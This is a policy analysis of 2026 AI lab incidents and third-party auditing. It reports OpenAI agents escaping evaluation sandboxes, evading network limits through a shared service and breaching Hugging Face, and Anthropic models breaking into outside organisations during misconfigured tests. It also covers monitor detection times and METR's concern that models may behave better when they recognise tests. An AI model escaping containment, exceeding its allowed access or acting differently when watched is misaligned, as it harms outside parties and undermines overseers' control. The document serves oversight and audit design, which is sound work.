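OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on its coding agents and frontier training runs, which it considered riskier.

OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests so it could measure a model's full abilities. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor can watch a model without blocking it. The computing power required for monitoring may be part of the reason. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to what the monitored models need to run.

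OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but the attack was already known, and OpenAI had used hindsight while investigating the breach to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The replay also doesn't establish whether anyone would have acted on the alert, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

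OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A developer running many agents would still need a strong sandbox. If one run in ten would otherwise include an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave about ten attacks in 10,000 runs.

### Misconfigured tests and outside partners

Anthropic had a different kind of failure. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The public therefore learned of the earliest cases at least three months after they happened. It is not established who first noticed them.

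ITPro named Irregular, a firm that developers used for testing, as the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI incident appears to be separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in infrastructure that OpenAI ran itself.

A misconfiguration is usually much easier to catch than an unknown flaw. Before each evaluation, a program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This check would take minutes. But when a contractor runs the environment, the developer may assume that the contractor has done the check, and the contractor may assume that the developer approved the settings.

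Outside testing therefore carries its own risk, because it can put a capable model with few safeguards on another organisation's computers. Embedded assessors such as METR's can avoid this by working on the developer's systems, but those systems need testing too. Wherever the test takes place, the contract should specify who checks the boundary, who watches the run and who can stop it.

OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. A partner could decline to follow these recommendations unless its contract made them binding. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations removed the immediate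 danger but meant outsiders learned less about the models' hacking abilities in the meantime.

### September's test of the repairs

After the July breach, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen and red-team its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI also now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which reverses the approach its staff took on 27 June.

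On 20 September, a mistake in the network's configuration let a model in training reach the internet. This time the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account.

The September incident comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The strengthened boundary failed within weeks, so a round of hardening and red-teaming had not made it reliable. Detection was much better than in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. One incident can't establish how dependable the new monitors are, especially as the timings come from OpenAI and its figures wouldn't include an escape that nobody detected.

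OpenAI has since begun regularly attacking its own sandboxes. In August, it was using its existing red-team processes for the first assessments and planning more automated ones. By 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its strongest models had attacked the new containment and found further ways around it. This red-teaming was useful because it tested the boundary from the inside, with attackers similar to those that had escaped, but it may miss attacks that a person or a differently trained model would try.

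OpenAI also no longer relies on the sandbox alone. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet and can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This ability to stop a workload would have limited the damage in July only if somebody had given the order.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so this was a statement of intent. The documentation would be more convincing if it specified which red-team result would stop a run. OpenAI's frameworks don't specify which result would stop a release.

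### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public by claiming that its sandboxes were secure and its monitoring was robust. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation.

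The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The total is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and how many tests it ran.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that California's suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

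OpenAI's technical report lends some support to the allegation that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI staff knew by 27 June that agents were using the shared service to get around network limits, though nobody knew which flaw the agents would use next. The report gives the state less support on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had made its public announcement three days earlier.

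The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. This may be because a vague framework contains little that a court can enforce. The state can argue that a general assurance about secure sandboxes misled people, and it doesn't have to show that OpenAI skipped a particular test.

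The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although the state may count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost far more. The case could also fill gaps in the public record, because the state could seek the test reports, including any that define the scope of OpenAI's penetration tests.

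### What staged attacks on banks have found

Financial regulators have more experience with this problem. In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, a programme of staged attacks on important financial firms. A specialist company first studies who is likely to attack the firm and how. Accredited testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems, and only a few employees know about the exercise. The firm has to plan repairs, and its regulators follow up on them.

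The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together so that the defenders can see which signs they missed.

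In its published, anonymised summaries of CBEST findings, the Bank of England repeatedly reports weaknesses such as poorly protected passwords, accounts with too much access, unpatched or badly configured systems, and networks that let an intruder move easily from one part to another. It also reports that firms fail to detect attacks or respond too slowly. OpenAI had several of these weaknesses in June and July. Workloads shared login details, agents moved between systems, and in late June staff let an evaluation continue after an alert.

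The same findings could recur even if repeat testing works. The Bank combines results from a changing group of firms, so a firm tested for the first time may have weaknesses that another has already repaired. Testers also become more skilled, which can keep the number of findings high even as defences improve. The published summaries don't follow individual firms from one test to the next, so readers can't tell whether a second test finds fewer problems because of the first. Results under TIBER-EU are confidential, and its public documents mostly explain how to run the tests.

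Regulators could answer the question without naming any firm. For firms tested twice, they could publish how many serious findings from the first test recurred in the second, and how much faster the defenders noticed the second attack. AI developers could publish the same figures for their sandboxes.

Developers could copy the way CBEST chooses its attacks, though a three-year interval would be far too long for a research environment that changes every few weeks. At OpenAI, the likely attacker was a model already running in the sandbox, and by late May staff had seen agents misuse the shared service. A CBEST-style team could have based its attack on that behaviour, started inside the sandbox and tried to reach the internet.

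## Do outside audits make developers safer?

Outside reviewers have persuaded Anthropic to improve the arguments in its risk assessments, and METR found that the company had publicly understated how much its research was speeding up. There is little public evidence that any developer has changed a safeguard or delayed a release because of an outside audit. The best evidence that audits can change behaviour comes from India, where factories polluted less after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

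### METR on sabotage

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Its reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and conceded that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

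A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and a draft of the company's internal critique, and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. They again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but they had two main objections to the reasoning:

- The model might recognise an artificial test and behave better than usual, and Anthropic had not analysed this in depth. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed.
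- Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic revised its report within three weeks, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had mostly considered bad goals that arise in reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Anthropic addressed both by improving the report, which made its case easier to check but didn't make Opus 4.6 safer.

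METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor closer to 100% of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, up from about 10%. It is unclear whether Anthropic followed this advice.

### A survey of sixteen people

In the spring, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim depended mainly on the same survey, in which Anthropic had asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

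Three of them had originally said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and four then said no. The fifth never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no.

The survey's wording was a bigger problem. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended a larger sample and an option below 1%. It also recommended more neutral wording, because staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that the results would help to rule a danger level in or out.

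METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. That public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody could have had it before the release. METR published its review on 8 May and noted that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already built.

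METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. Probably no one would have noticed the miscounted response without a reviewer who could ask about individual answers.

### Just under a factor of two

METR's reviews in November produced a more consequential disagreement. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

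Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress to define "dramatic acceleration", which helps determine whether outside review is compulsory. The measured figure of 1.97 is just below that threshold, though practically the same as two. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed how much more certain Anthropic had made the public one.

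METR's estimate is also uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People can work much faster on their own tasks without the whole company speeding up as much, but the gap between the two figures is another reason not to base a risk assessment on what staff report about themselves.

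Readers can check very little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. In its exercise with four developers earlier in the year, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements help readers judge how much they must rely on METR's word, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised to announce new steps on safety and security. He linked those steps to the rapid improvement of AI, so they may not be a response to the review.

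### Weapons risks, and the embedded assessors

SecureBio's pilot review covers the August report's chemical and biological chapter. In this kind of review, the assessor sees the non-public data behind the developer's conclusion, asks follow-up questions and draws its own conclusion about the risk. Anthropic does not appear to have arranged a comparable review on biology before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, although it let outsiders assess a similar version of the model for other risks.

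The August report includes an example of what a biosecurity reviewer could add. Anthropic had left its biological filters off for some contractors' conversations, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search those conversations for harmful content. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a reasonable check, but reading flagged transcripts can't reveal what the search missed. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

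By early December 2026, none of the embedded assessors appeared to have published any findings. METR's November work at Anthropic came from an older arrangement, and Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI, announced in mid-November, is unlikely to finish before March 2027. A small team may also be limited in how much it can cover. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six employees will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having no one there.

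### How an honest auditor can still mislead

In every review described here, METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time. METR also openly criticised the company's evidence, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But the developer's power over its auditors could distort the results even if nobody lies.

Suppose Heron's developer can choose among six honest reviewers, two of whom accept weaker evidence. If it keeps inviting those two back, its published reviews will become more favourable without any reviewer changing her mind.

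Evaluators can face pressure from developers even when they refuse payment. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that the access and free use they give it "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer could lose the chance to test its next model.

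A developer that controls access can also limit what an evaluator has time to find. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

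If developers can block publication, the public could see only the favourable reviews. Anthropic could have blocked publication of both of METR's reviews from the first half of 2026, but it let METR announce that each was under way, so readers could have asked questions if one had never appeared. METR has said it wants developers to be able to redact reviews but not block them.

Developers have good reasons for some redactions. METR assessed the five redactions in the February sabotage report and thought that publishing any of those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It suggested only that Anthropic could release part of one passage and explain more accurately why it redacted another. Such an assessment is much more reassuring than the developer's own word, and outside reviewers could provide one for every report.

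The evaluation sector has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom. People with the necessary skills have often worked with the developers or know their staff. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with AI company employees and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews exclude reviewers with close personal ties to its staff, so METR might have to leave some of its people off such a review.

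Accenture has a conflict of interest. Its subsidiary Faculty will evaluate Anthropic's models while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so a damning report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that neither company's announcement addressed this.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where high-polluting factories had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

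Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system and left the others under the old one.

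| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
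| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Engineers also took surprise measurements at some factories under the old system, so they could calculate the false reports in both groups. Many of the false readings there were just below the limit, where they attracted little attention. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved, not merely which auditors did the work.

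Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

### Would the Gujarat reform work for AI?

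Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They also introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, higher pay achieves little if a factory can still bribe the auditor, and repeat measurements give weak incentives if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to be hired.

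AI is harder to audit than pollution. An engineer can remeasure the same chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the risk of sabotage, and two careful, honest reviewers could disagree about it. Randomly assigning auditors is also harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills and a developer would have to trust an auditor it didn't choose with its most valuable secrets.

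The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. More truthful reports probably reduced pollution because factories expected the regulator to act on them. Developers have less reason to fear a critical review if it leads to no penalty, although customers and investors may read it.

The problem in Gujarat was also cruder than anything established at Anthropic. Anthropic's public claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" was just on the safe side of a threshold, as the false readings were. But a single figure doesn't establish a pattern, and Anthropic gave METR the private version, which showed the difference between the two.

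Some parts of the reform would transfer more easily than others. A regulator could collect fees from developers and pay auditors from a common fund, so that no auditor depended on one client's goodwill. It could also have a second team repeat a random fifth of each auditor's checks. For Heron, that team might compare the classifier's live settings with the system card again, or rerun a sample of the jailbreak tests on the same version of the model. Repeat checks would work best for factual questions like these, which make up much of the compliance audit that Illinois will require.

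There are too few frontier developers for a convincing trial in which some companies choose their own auditors and others have auditors appointed by an independent body. Researchers could instead randomise individual claims. If the developers' frameworks contained 200 claims that an auditor could check, the independent body could appoint auditors for a random half and let the developers choose for the rest. A separate team would recheck a sample from each half without knowing who had appointed the auditor.

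### Compulsory audits can be deficient too

American public companies have had to hire outside auditors for decades, and the auditors still make many mistakes. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

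The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% of those in 2024. In these cases, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The four largest firms did better, with rates of 26% and 20%.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors choose many audits they expect to be difficult. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. But financial auditors have detailed standards, long training and a regulator that reads their files, and many still sign opinions they haven't adequately supported. AI auditors have none of these advantages yet, so legally requiring developers to hire them won't ensure good work.

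The public can at least learn from the inspections how often audits fall short, which nobody yet knows for AI audits. California's planned scheme for designating AI auditors could provide this information if the state inspected a random sample of the auditors' files and published the deficiency rate.
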